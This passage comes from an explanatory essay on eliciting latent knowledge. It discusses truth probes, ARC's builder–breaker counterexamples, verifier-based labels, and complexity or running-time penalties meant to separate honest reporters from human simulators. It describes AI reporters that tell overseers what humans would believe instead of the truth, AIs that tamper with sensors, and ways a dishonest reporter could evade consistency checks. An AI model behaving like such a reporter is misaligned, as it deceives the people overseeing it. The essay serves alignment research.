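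A reader of Burns's post argued that the number of truth-like features could be exponential in the number of facts. Imagine activations with one number for each fact, positive when a text asserts the fact and negative when it denies it. A probe can weight each fact +1 or −1 independently, so d facts allow 2ᵈ probes, all perfectly consistent about negation. Labelling n facts leaves 2ᵈ⁻ⁿ probes, which cover every possible combination of answers about the remaining facts, so the labels give no information about those facts. The reader thought this exact encoding unlikely, but expected real models to store facts in groups, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, and to represent "the truth" as a combination of groups. One label might then settle a whole group, provided the group contains a checkable fact.

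Some experimental results seem to support a long list. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) ran CCS 20 times, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, removing the original CCS direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these probes often worked too, so Roger concluded that identifying the right direction would take at least 20 bits.

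Burns replied that we should count the features that give different answers, not the directions a probe can use. This is also the best reply to the objection about viewpoints. If ten numbers in the activations all carry nearly the same signal, ten probes at right angles to each other can each read it, and they will agree on almost every statement, so nobody needs a label to choose between them. Burns suspected that the true and false statements formed two well-separated clusters, which many different probes could divide. One of Roger's own results fits this. Removing a single direction, the one from the average false statement to the average true one, reduced accuracy to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there was "functionally one" truth-like feature.

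The reply addresses the 20 directions but gives little help in choosing between T and V. Roger used standard datasets of questions that people can answer, and kept only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels scored at least 90%. On those datasets, T, H and V would look like a single feature.

More recent work on role-play also supports Burns, up to a point. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as 15 characters, including Charles Darwin. They then used a truth probe on false statements that each character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" transmits light. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, the fine-tuning raised these statements' scores by only 0.05. The model answered as the character 98% of the time when asked about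 things like its name and birthplace, yet it still mostly represented the character's errors as false. So a model that can voice hundreds of viewpoints doesn't necessarily hold hundreds of rival versions of the truth. A more thorough form of character training raised the scores by 0.12, so the separation between what a model says in character and what it represents as true isn't complete.

However, Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. Separate instructions produced the two sets of statements, so differences in wording may explain some of this accuracy. Still, the result suggests that what someone would endorse can be a separate feature in a model's activations, and one that is easy to read.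 H, which is one of the ingredients of V, would be a feature of this kind.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would be easy to choose from even a short list. They expect a very capable model to simulate many other agents and to represent their knowledge in much the same way as its own. Some could be nearly identical to the model. Imagining being wrong about a claim helps in thinking it through, so a model might represent an agent that shares all its beliefs except that one. Such an agent would pass every check on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solid evidence for this, and they find it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from knowledge it attributes to others. They spent some time looking for a way to search for that difference and didn't find one.

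## Why better labels may only produce a better simulated human

If a model can simulate people who know almost as much as it does, one response is to improve the labels until no simulated person could match them. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues considered labels from people who know more than an ordinary viewer of the SmartVault's cameras. Each time, they found that a simulation of a better-informed person would fit the new labels too. Extending their argument to proof checkers is again an inference.

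### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train a reporter and a breaker describes a world where the proposal might fail, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions there. The builder then says how an honest reporter would behave in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can reply that the breaker's story contradicts itself or that training would produce the honest reporter. If either reply works, the breaker has to find a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal.

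A failure counts only if it is clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer despite knowing that it is wrong. For example, a reporter clearly fails if it says the diamond is safe after a thief has taken it and left a fake. The case doesn't count if a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, because it is debatable whether the diamond has gone. But the breaker doesn't have to show that a failure is likely, since one possible scenario is enough to rule out a proposal.

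### Three better sources of labels

The builder starts by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose a person could think of 100 different software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them in a plan to fool the observers. An observer who thinks of three others finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is working. The operator labels it as not working, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets this example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

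However, the observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it. The breaker therefore proposes a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws or, more generally, who reasons from the evidence as well as possible using human concepts. Perfect reasoning of this kind is infeasible because, for instance, working out what an encrypted message from the operator says could take impossibly long.

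But the reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will show a normal picture, it must have found the flaw, and a reporter that shares its computation can find the flaw too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the direct translator would also answer wrongly. Either way, the labels don't favor the direct translator. The two reporters start to give different answers later, when a more capable AI uses something outside human understanding, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people.

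The builder next proposes teaching people the missing physics, using AI assistants to speed up the science. Proposals for training such assistants safely include debate and iterated amplification. Roughly speaking, these methods break a hard task into smaller ones until a person can check the smallest. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the methods work. An operator who had learned about the transistors could then carry out the attack and label it correctly, and that example would rule out a simulation of a person with today's knowledge.

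The breaker answers that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the loss. It keeps whatever improves the predictions, whether or not anyone could understand it, while science adds only what people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far more compute to train if it also had to explain why a protein folds as it does.

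ARC wants a method that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, so that developers have no economic reason to skip it. Within that budget, people might never learn everything the predictor knows. The reporter that survives training would then simulate the best-informed people the budget can produce and fail to report any tampering they couldn't detect.

If gradient descent finds more, people could try to adopt what it finds. A speculative method called imitative generalization searches for the change to a person's picture of the world that gives the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible. To evaluate each change, it trains a model to forecast what a person, with AI help, would predict after adopting it. A person who adopted the winning change could label cases that even the assisted scientists get wrong.

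This time the breaker's objection is ontology mismatch, meaning that the best predictive model of the world might not represent diamonds or robbers at all. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the best model tracks individual atoms and computes the camera's data directly from them. Adding a fact about how atoms make up a person would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so nothing in the search favors adding it. Someone using this model could predict every pixel of the video and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault.

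Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens giving us the code for a simulation we live in. With enough time, people might work out which parts of the code correspond to everyday objects, and the right match might be obvious once found. But Christiano and colleagues don't know how to specify what makes a match correct. If people just search for one that gives the right answers on labelled examples, they could get a human simulator again.

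### Where a verifier fits in

Where no verifier applies, V, the feature for what a human running the verifier would conclude, gives a human opinion. ARC's three strategies improve that opinion. When ordinary viewers write the labels, V gives an ordinary viewer's opinion of the diamond. With the other strategies, it would give the opinion of a more careful or better-informed person. Adding verifiers instead lets V give a verdict on more statements.

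Unlike all three strategies, verified labels don't depend on human understanding, so for statements that a verifier can settle, it doesn't matter if gradient descent learns faster than scientists do. The operator's labels have the advantage of covering statements about diamonds and cameras, which a proof checker can't settle, including cases in which the camera fools everyone watching. Combining the two kinds of label would rule out more simulated people than either would alone, but it would still leave one who runs every available verifier and otherwise reasons as well as the best-informed operator.

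The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions to ELK in early 2022. *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals. Many people suggested AI assistance, and ARC replied that its "human simulator" already represented the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train the next one, and so on. People at that limit would surely have proof checkers, so a simulator of someone with today's verifiers is one of the weaker human simulators that ARC's argument covers.

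ARC acknowledged that the strongest simulator might be too slow or complex for training to produce, or might be harmless because it answers every question correctly. Even if it sometimes answers incorrectly, better labels can make a reporter more useful without making it honest, because a reporter that leaves out only what the best-assisted people would miss is safer than one that leaves out whatever a casual viewer would miss.

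### A sequence of better judges

Some entrants hoped a model could learn from the way judgments improve. They imagined a sequence of judges H(1), H(2), H(3) and so on, each more careful than the last or with more time for scientific inquiry, who eventually settle on the right answer to any question. A model trained on the judgments of the first N might then continue the trend to the truth.

As a simple example of a verifier, let H(n) be a judge who divides a large number by each of the first n primes and calls it prime if none divides it evenly. H(22) tries every prime up to 79, H(25) tries every prime up to 97, and H(26) also tries 101.

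| Number | H(22) | H(25) | H(26) | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,051 = 83 × 97 | prime | not prime | not prime | not prime |
| 8,053 | prime | prime | prime | prime |
| 10,403 = 101 × 103 | prime | prime | not prime | not prime |
| 11,021 = 103 × 107 | prime | prime | prime | not prime |

ARC objected that training on the first N judges could produce a model of some later judge, H(M), rather than the truth. Suppose the labels come from H(1) to H(25), and the model learns to imitate H(26). It is better than any judge it learned from, but wrong about 11,021. The labels don't reveal the mistake, because if H(26) misses a factor, every earlier judge misses it too. In the last row, the labels even count against the truth.

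A model might learn what a prime is anyway, because the rule is simple. Questions about the diamond are more worrying, because simulating H(M) may be simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. If it is, ARC sees nothing in the training that would favor the direct translator.

We could rule out H(26) by tagging each label with the number of the judge who gave it. H(26) then does badly on the labels tagged 22, because it doesn't copy that judge's mistakes, such as calling 8,051 prime. To fit all the labels, the model has to learn how the answer depends on the tag, and we could then ask it for a much later judge's answer. But ARC expected that the simplest way to fit tagged labels would be to model the process that produces them. If that process could never produce a tag of one trillion, the model might treat the tag as an accident, such as a typing error, and its answer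 would then be little evidence of what an excellent judge would say.

### Training in simulation

Other entrants proposed training in simulated worlds, where people can look up what really happened. The simulation's records would act as a verifier, providing correct labels even for tampering that fools everyone who watches the simulated video. This is a major advantage over proofs.

ARC doubted that anyone could build simulations that were varied and realistic enough. A predictor trained only in poor simulations would do worse than competitors trained on the real world. If the predictor were trained on both, its reporter might translate directly in the simulations and do something else in reality. A learned simulator could be more realistic, but people would then have to find out what was happening inside it, which is the ELK problem again.

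Mathematics carries the same risk, because a reporter could learn to translate directly for theorems and simulate human opinion for everything else, as V does. The change from theorems to real vaults should, if anything, be easier for a model to detect than the change from simulated vaults to real ones, since a real vault looks more like a simulated vault than like a theorem.

### Withholding the verifier

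One way to choose the labelled items is to keep the verifier away from the people whose judgments the model might simulate, but this doesn't separate T, the truth feature, from V. For example, those people would guess whether 8,051 is prime, and a separate team would run the check and supply the label. H, the unaided-human feature, simulates the people who guess. This setup would rule out H but not V, because the verdict is the same whoever runs the verifier.

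The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* reaches a similar result for cameras. It considers adding a second set of sensors that the model is never trained to predict. People see the extra readings before they answer questions, which might let them notice tampering that the original cameras miss. But the reporter might forecast the readings of all the sensors and then predict what a person would conclude from them. It might detect the hidden sensors or infer their locations from the owners' past behavior. Even when uncertain about a sensor, it could include a forecast of that sensor's reading. Hiding a proof checker should work even less well, because a model can forecast a reliable checker's verdict without identifying which checker people are using.

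Withholding evidence at random has a similar weakness. Some entrants in the contest suggested removing parts of the input so that a simulator couldn't reliably predict whether people had seen a revealing clue. ARC responded with a simulator that assumes people saw enough to be confident, because otherwise they wouldn't have put the example in the training set. If every label comes from a verifier, the labels would reveal the same information, because a statement would have a label only if some verifier could settle it.

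A withheld verifier could do more if it settled statements that the model didn't predict anyone could check. If researchers found a way to check a new class of statements about which people are often wrong, a V feature built around the old verifiers would still match human opinion on that class, so a few labels could separate it from T. This would be progress, although it might work only once, because the model could learn that the new class was checkable if the new labels went into further training. Researchers would do better to use the labels only to choose between features the model already has.

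Even then, the labels would not rule out a larger simulator that tracks what people would conclude after any check they might ever run. It matches T on the new class and differs from T only where no check would help. ARC describes such a case, in which an AI has secretly built many tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes that pass nearly any test. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk. No hidden sensor would reveal the replacement.

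### Planting an answer

The person who makes an item can know an answer that nobody else can work out. For example, someone could multiply two large primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 7. An observer could only guess, even with a computer that would quickly confirm the right factors if given them.

Whether the label helps depends on whether the model can factor the number. If it can't, T has to guess too. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that hard enough encryption could stump both reporters. If the model can factor the number, a person shown the factors could confirm them by multiplying. The label therefore rules out a simulator of someone working alone, but not a simulator of someone who has seen and checked the model's findings.

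Planted answers don't have to be mathematical. Suppose someone secretly puts a diamond in one of two identical boxes and records which one. The model can tell which box it is from tiny movements in the video, but viewers can't, and they have no verifier to run. T gives the right box, while V can only guess. T and V can differ here because verifiers can't settle the question. Planting the diamond is a small-scale version of the operator strategy, and a simulator that predicts what the person who hid the diamond would say still fits the labels.

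That simulator answers truthfully about the boxes, but problems arise later, when an AI finds a plan that no person could have designed. Christiano and colleagues consider a reporter that still predicts what a human operator would say about such a plan. A human who carried it out would probably have found it by chance and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching, so the simulated operator would say that the diamond was safe. They add that the most likely explanation for the plan might be worse than chance, for instance that someone had killed the operator and a more intelligent AI was now making the decisions.

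### Using the verifier's known mistakes

A verifier's mistakes favor V when they are used as training labels. Researchers who know about the mistakes could reverse this effect by correcting those labels. The labels would then match T but not a simulator of someone who trusts the verifier.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses a suitable verifier, the Fermat test, though for a different purpose. The test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a, raising it to the power n, and dividing the result by n. If the remainder is a, the number passes. Primes always pass, and most other numbers soon fail. For example, 15 fails when a is 2, because 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

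A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and because subtracting 1 from each of them gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

Suppose the training set labels "561 is prime" as false. T also outputs "false", but a simulator of someone who relies on the Fermat test outputs "true". The label penalizes that simulator as much as a wrong label penalizes T.

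But whoever supplied the correct label had to know that 561 isn't prime. They could have divided it by 3 or used a stronger test, such as Rabin–Miller. That test starts with 2⁵⁶⁰, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and repeatedly halves the exponent. 2²⁸⁰ also leaves 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves 1 too. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 can't be prime. A simulator of someone who runs this stronger test also gives the right answer, so the label doesn't rule out that simulator.

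The same applies to proof checkers. Someone could use the soundness bug that Lean had in 2026 to make the old version accept a false statement, and then label the statement "false". This would rule out a simulator of a person who trusts the old version, but not of one who uses the repaired version. If people know that a verifier is wrong, they know it from some other source, and a simulated person could use that source too. Mistakes that nobody knows about can't break the tie in T's favor.

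ARC also notes that a model might have learned only the Fermat test and have nothing inside it that distinguishes 561 from a prime. No label could then pick out the truth feature for this question, because the model wouldn't have one. ARC hopes that sufficiently different mechanisms, such as being prime and being a Carmichael number, can always be told apart efficiently. It gives perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of this is true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

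### Possible failures and likely ones

These counterexamples show only what could happen. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that its failures are possible and doesn't estimate how probable they are. Likewise, showing that a larger simulator would fit the labels doesn't show that a real model contains one, or that training would produce it.

ARC has several reasons for working on the worst case anyway. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on AI at about human level could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. There might also be little warning, since a method that relies on people catching an AI's mistakes would seem to work until people could no longer catch them. Christiano adds that thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, so researchers can test many ideas on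 paper in the time it would take to run one experiment.

Some people object that no real network reasons with a tidy Bayes net or a simulation of atoms. Christiano doesn't expect real networks to be that simple either, but thinks they will do some things that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating. Christiano also thinks a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning unless it somehow benefits from the complexity, and hasn't seen a method that does.

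Failure stories still have to make sense. Christiano noticed that the story about atoms was inconsistent as first told, because a computer can't run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer. The objection to imitative generalization remained in a weaker form, in which the model used unfamiliar concepts instead of individual atoms. When the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked how convincing a failure story had to be, Christiano replied that a story was "basically plausible until proven implausible".

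That low bar has a drawback. One critic of the builder–breaker method argued that it can push researchers towards contorted solutions to speculative dangers, when an experiment might show that a simple method works. A defender replied that the builder is free to run the experiment, but doubted that results from today's models would hold for much more capable ones. Both points apply to V. Researchers can test whether current models contain such a feature, but a negative result wouldn't settle whether later models do.

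Christiano did not think theory should replace experiments, and gave about even odds that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered. If they had to manage a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would use better labels but wouldn't rely on them alone. They say they would train many reporters on different kinds of data and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They would also push debate and similar methods as far as possible, and withhold some data from the predictor so that it couldn't be sure what the human evaluators could detect.

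In the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) went on to consider penalties on a reporter's complexity and computation. Its later work relies less on labels. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using examples without tampering to find the normal reason why a predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. Researchers would test whether that reason still applies to each new plan. If the camera shows a diamond for some other reason, they would have grounds for suspicion even if no human could say what had gone wrong. *returning to arc*, a post by the group's returning executive director, describes a similar research agenda of finding mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and using them to detect misalignment.

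## The view that labels work when combined with a cost on complexity or computation

If verified labels don't distinguish T, the truth feature, from V, the feature that simulates a human running the verifier, even a slight preference on other grounds will decide between them. Several proposals therefore start from this tie and penalize something simulators might have more of than honest reporters, such as length, running time or inconsistency.

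In the penalties that Christiano and colleagues describe, training minimizes a sum:

total = label loss + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. Two reporters that fit the labels equally well have the same label loss, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total loss. If the penalty is a reporter's length in bits, it works like a prior probability that halves with each extra bit. A reporter 10 bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as probable, and labels that both fit equally well don't change that ratio.

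Wrong labels do change the odds between T and V. At the 1% noise rate used earlier, each mistake that V predicts multiplies the odds in V's favor by 99, or about 6.6 bits. If T started 1,000 bits ahead, it would still be ahead after 150 such mistakes and would fall behind at the 151st.

### Penalizing length

A direct translator is like a dictionary that locates each human concept in the predictor's world model. A human simulator has to contain the concepts and the relations between them, because it reasons the way a person would. This suggests that the translator is shorter. The difference in length could be larger for a reporter that answers only one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds, because the translator would then need only a few dictionary entries while the simulator would still need most of the human model.

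The problem is that the dictionary, unlike the human model, has no fixed size. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three simple rules. Some patterns of cells move across the grid like objects. In their example, a predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are on in each large block. They know one object as "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally.

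The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator only has to store how the objects behave, and a large object may behave as simply as a small one. The simulator is therefore shorter than the translator if the objects are large enough.

Simulating a person with a verifier takes slightly more code, for the verifier and a rule about when to use it. But this extra length is also fixed. For example, testing for primes by trial division takes a few lines of code, however large the predictor is. The counterexample therefore seems to apply to V as well, though Christiano and colleagues don't discuss formal verifiers.

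### Penalizing running time

A simulator has to work through the human model to answer even one question, whereas a translator looks the answer up. A penalty on running time might therefore favor the translator. But looking up an answer could mean reading a great many variables in a predictor that has 10¹³ of them. If the simulator's running time stayed the same as predictors grew, the simulator would eventually be faster.

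But the simulator's running time may increase, because matching good labels requires it to draw the best inferences it can from the evidence, and some of these can be extremely hard. The translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made to predict the video, and this advantage might grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the ones before it. They couldn't rule out a clever dataset on which the translator saves enough computation for training to favor it over the simulator, and they left this for further research.

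The problems in such a dataset would have to be hard for the simulator but already solved by the predictor. Translation would also have to be the best way to save time, since a simulator might find other shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues would be satisfied if the fastest reporter used translation as only one step among several, because researchers might then be able to extract that step and use it alone. They thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that improved penalties would produce such a reporter. They had no general method for writing hard enough problems and would have asked highly skilled people to invent them case by case.

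Verifiable problems seem to provide cases where reading an answer from the predictor takes much less computation than working it out. One example is the earlier question of whether the smaller of two secretly chosen primes ends in 7. If each prime has 15 digits, someone who knows only their product and uses trial division might have to try up to 30 trillion primes. A translator only has to read off the last digit if the predictor has already found the factors.

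A simulator of a person with a verifier has three ways to answer:

| Method | Extra work compared with the translator |
| --- | --- |
| Search for the factors by trial division | Up to 30 trillion divisions |
| Read the factors from the predictor, then multiply them as the person would | One multiplication |
| Read the factors from the predictor and assume the multiplication will confirm them | None |

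A penalty on running time rules out the search and favors skipping the multiplication, which leaves only the translator's method. So hard verifiable problems probably could force a reporter to read the predictor's knowledge, which is an advantage over easy ones. But this works only for formal statements, because the difficulty of factoring doesn't make it any harder to predict what viewers will believe about a diamond.

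To apply the same pressure to questions about the diamond, people would need hard problems about diamonds with trustworthy labels, such as labels from an operator who arranged the scene. Encryption doesn't remove this need. Suppose someone writes an encrypted note about which of two boxes holds the diamond. Decrypting the note verifies what was written, but the note could be wrong. A reporter could learn to read such notes perfectly and still report whatever the camera appears to show.

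### Penalizing late reading

The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show, so a reporter that relies on the final video is suspect. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. They would also penalize the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the earliest variables and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

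For example, a thief might take the diamond and put up a fake screen that later rips. An honest reporter can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a simulator has to wait until the predictor has also worked out the rip, because the rip determines what viewers will believe.

In other cases, though, a reporter can work out what people will believe before it can work out what is true. Suppose a very competent thief tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, it is clear that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty favors a reporter that uses it.

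V can use the same shortcut for the diamond. For formal statements it doesn't need one, because it can read the predictor's credence at the same point as T does.

### Penalizing inconsistency

A simulator looks for a convincing answer to each question separately, so its answers may not fit together. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a harmless-looking pattern of memory access is the first step in corrupting the camera. When the pattern occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People notice the pattern but don't understand what it means, and they put the chance of tampering at 1%.

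When the diamond looks safe, a person with these beliefs thinks tampering and a successful defense are equally likely, but very unlikely to occur together. Over many cases, the simulator's answers indicate tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers don't have this correlation, so a penalty on strange correlations would disfavor the simulator.

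A bad reporter could respond by adjusting its answers until they looked consistent. To do that, it has to know where human beliefs go wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find out would be slow, but a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, running this smaller model many times takes almost no computation by comparison.

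Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive. They compare the checks to questioning two suspects who can't communicate. In complexity theory, a questioner with limited computing power can verify far more this way than by questioning one suspect. A reporter is in a similar position if it can't predict which other cases its answer will be compared with. Giving false answers that stay consistent across every possible comparison might then take more computation than answering truthfully.

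Consistency checks could also compare answers to questions a verifier can settle with answers to questions it can't. Suppose a vault's lock opens only when someone types in the smaller prime factor of a certain number, and that factor ends in 7. A doctored video shows the lock opening for a code that ends in 3. V gives the right last digit for the factor, but its answer to whether the lock opened for the code in the video is yes, because viewers believe it did. T's answers wouldn't conflict in this way. The check would catch V, but it could miss a simulator of a more thoughtful person who noticed the conflict and wrongly concluded that the lock was broken.

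### What the labels leave to the penalty

A simple comparison of lengths separates what verified labels do from what the penalty has to do. Let:

- a be the number of bits needed to translate the predictor's knowledge of formal statements
- b be the additional bits needed to translate everything else
- h be the bits needed for a model of human opinion
- s be the bits needed to switch between the verifier's verdicts and human opinion

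T then has a penalty of a + b. V has a penalty of a + h + s, assuming it reads the answers to formal questions from the predictor. H, which simulates a person without a verifier, has a penalty of only h. The figures below are invented, with a = 3,000, h = 1,000 and s = 200.

| Feature | Cost | If b = 7,000 | If b = 900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | h | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| T | a + b | 10,000 | 3,900 |
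| V | a + h + s | 4,200 | 4,200 |

Without verified labels, H is the shortest whether b is 900 or 7,000. Verified labels rule H out because it gets too many formal statements wrong. Of those left, T is the shortest by 300 bits if b is 900, but V is the shortest by 5,800 bits if b is 7,000.

So labels that can't separate T from V can still determine whether T is selected. They add a to the penalty on both, so a cancels out, and T is selected if b is less than h + s. More labels of the same kind don't change that comparison. Christiano hopes that models represent truth simply enough for a linear probe, which amounts to hoping that b is small. If the predictor stored the truth of every sentence in the same place, b could be close to zero. ARC objects to a penalty on length because b might keep growing while h and s stay the same.

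V might also avoid needing a by containing a verifier and running it, instead of reading the predictor's knowledge. If a trial-division program took 100 bits, V would total 1,000 + 200 + 100, or 1,300 bits, and would beat T even with b at 900. Hard problems combined with a penalty on running time would prevent this, so the two kinds of penalty may work better together than separately.

Another shortcut is harder to block. The predictor may already contain a good model of people, since it has to predict what they do. It may even predict which label will end up in the training set. V could then use that prediction, and the penalty for doing so might be much smaller than a. Christiano and colleagues give this possibility less attention, because a reporter that couldn't reuse the predictor's model of people could still build its own. But it was the main worry behind a scheme that Christiano proposed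 earlier in 2021.

### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano supposed that a model of the world takes perhaps a trillion bits. Adding a part that answers questions honestly takes 10,000 more, because it has to specify how language relates to the model's internal concepts. Adding a part that predicts the labellers' answers takes only 1,000 more, because the world model already includes people who speak the language. Selecting only for short models would therefore favour the one that predicts the labellers' answers over the honest one.

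The honest model contains information about language twice, in the translation and in the description of people. Christiano's idea was to specify the translation first, then use it to describe people in fewer bits.

A condition can save bits. For example, suppose part of a model has 2²⁰ possible versions, so specifying one takes 20 bits. If only one version in 1,024 passes a certain test, then 1,024 versions pass, and specifying one of them takes only 10 bits, which saves 10.

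In Christiano's scheme, the model has two output heads, or parts that produce answers. Training proceeds in two stages:

1. It specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. It fills in the rest of the world model, on the condition that the two heads agree on a set of carefully labeled questions. A random description of people would almost never lead to correct use of language. Christiano supposed that only 1 in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ would, so the condition saves 10,000 bits and this stage costs N/2 − 10,000.

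The total is N + 1,000, the same as for the dishonest model. Christiano expected this step only to remove honesty's disadvantage.

Christiano hoped that the advantage would come from the simple and complex labelling processes, the counterparts of H and V. The heads have to agree on the small dataset, where the simple process is right. The first head also has to fit the larger dataset, whose labels correct some of the simple process's mistakes. Christiano supposed that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex one takes 2,000, and answering honestly takes 10,000.

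Each head could do any of these, which makes nine pairs:

| First head | Second head | Bits beyond N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | Simple | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Honest | Complex | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 |
| Complex | Simple | At least 2,000, minus any saving from agreement |
| Complex | Complex | 2,000 |
| Complex | Honest | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Simple | Any of the three | Doesn't fit the larger dataset |

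Two identical heads agree regardless of what the people in the world model are like, so their agreement saves no bits. Pairing the honest head with the simple one needs the fewest bits overall, provided that agreement between the complex and simple heads saves less than 1,000 bits. Researchers would then use the first head's answers.

Christiano called the assumptions "somewhat-heroic". The small dataset has to contain enough information to recover all 10,000 bits of the honest head, even though it includes only questions that the simple process gets right. Agreement between the two labelling processes has to be fairly unsurprising, and the complex process has to be harder to describe than the simple one. He was most hopeful about this when the complex process used AI assistants, because a model can't easily simulate other models as large as itself.

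A proof checker is much easier to predict than a group of AI assistants. If V replaces the complex process, it might take only 1,200 bits (again an invented figure), and the honest head's lead over a pair of V heads would fall from 1,000 bits to 200. But V and H agree by definition on ordinary questions, so if the small dataset contained only those, their agreement would save no bits, as Christiano's argument requires. Verifiers could also easily supply the larger dataset's corrections. They therefore fit the scheme reasonably well, but the result still depends on the lengths of the heads.

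### Other ways to save the bits

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the scheme with Christiano, looked for ways a dishonest model could exploit it. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021) first asks whether the scheme is needed. A world model that includes people should contain plenty of information about language, and an honest head might be able to reuse it without special training. But if the world model represents people as networks of neurons, that information could be hard to extract. If it represents their reasoning directly, the honest head might copy their mistakes along with their language.

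Hubinger's main objection is that a dishonest model can save bits too, because agreement between the heads is not the only condition that narrows down the world model. A dishonest model could require, for instance, that one part of each training input be predictable from the rest. This might determine most of the world model, including how people use language. An honest model could impose the same condition, but agreement between its heads would then save few additional bits, and much of the honest head's 10,000 bits would not be offset.

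One repair is to require agreement on all possible inputs, not just those in the dataset. This makes the dishonest model's condition harder to exploit, but it also includes questions that no person could answer, so the scheme has to exclude anything people wouldn't understand. Training could then fill in a model of people who understand nothing, and the heads would never have to agree. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it essentially fatal to the repaired version, though the original version had a problem that seemed just as serious.

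Hubinger suggested defining, without reference to any model of people, a set of basic facts on which human and honest answers should always match. Simple arithmetic would be easy to define this way, but requiring people to be right about 12 × 12 reveals little about how they use the word "diamond". The requirement would help offset a, the translation of formal statements, but would not offset most of b.

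Christiano and colleagues later considered a related penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator gives nonsense if someone rearranges the predictor's internal variables, but a simulator that reads only the video keeps working. V falls between the two because its answers about formal statements also depend on where the predictor stores them.

However, a simulator could memorize what the right predictor looks like, run a quick spot check, and output nonsense whenever the check fails, so that it works with only that predictor. Memorizing adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics might be when huge numbers of atoms follow the same few laws. The translator's dictionary could still be long, because people don't describe diamonds atom by atom.

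### Growing an honest reporter

Some entrants in the 2022 prize contest proposed starting with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the simplest way to answer. As the Alignment Research Center describes the idea, researchers would then train a sequence of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last and each with its own reporter. They would penalize each reporter for how much it differs from the previous one, rather than for its total length. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

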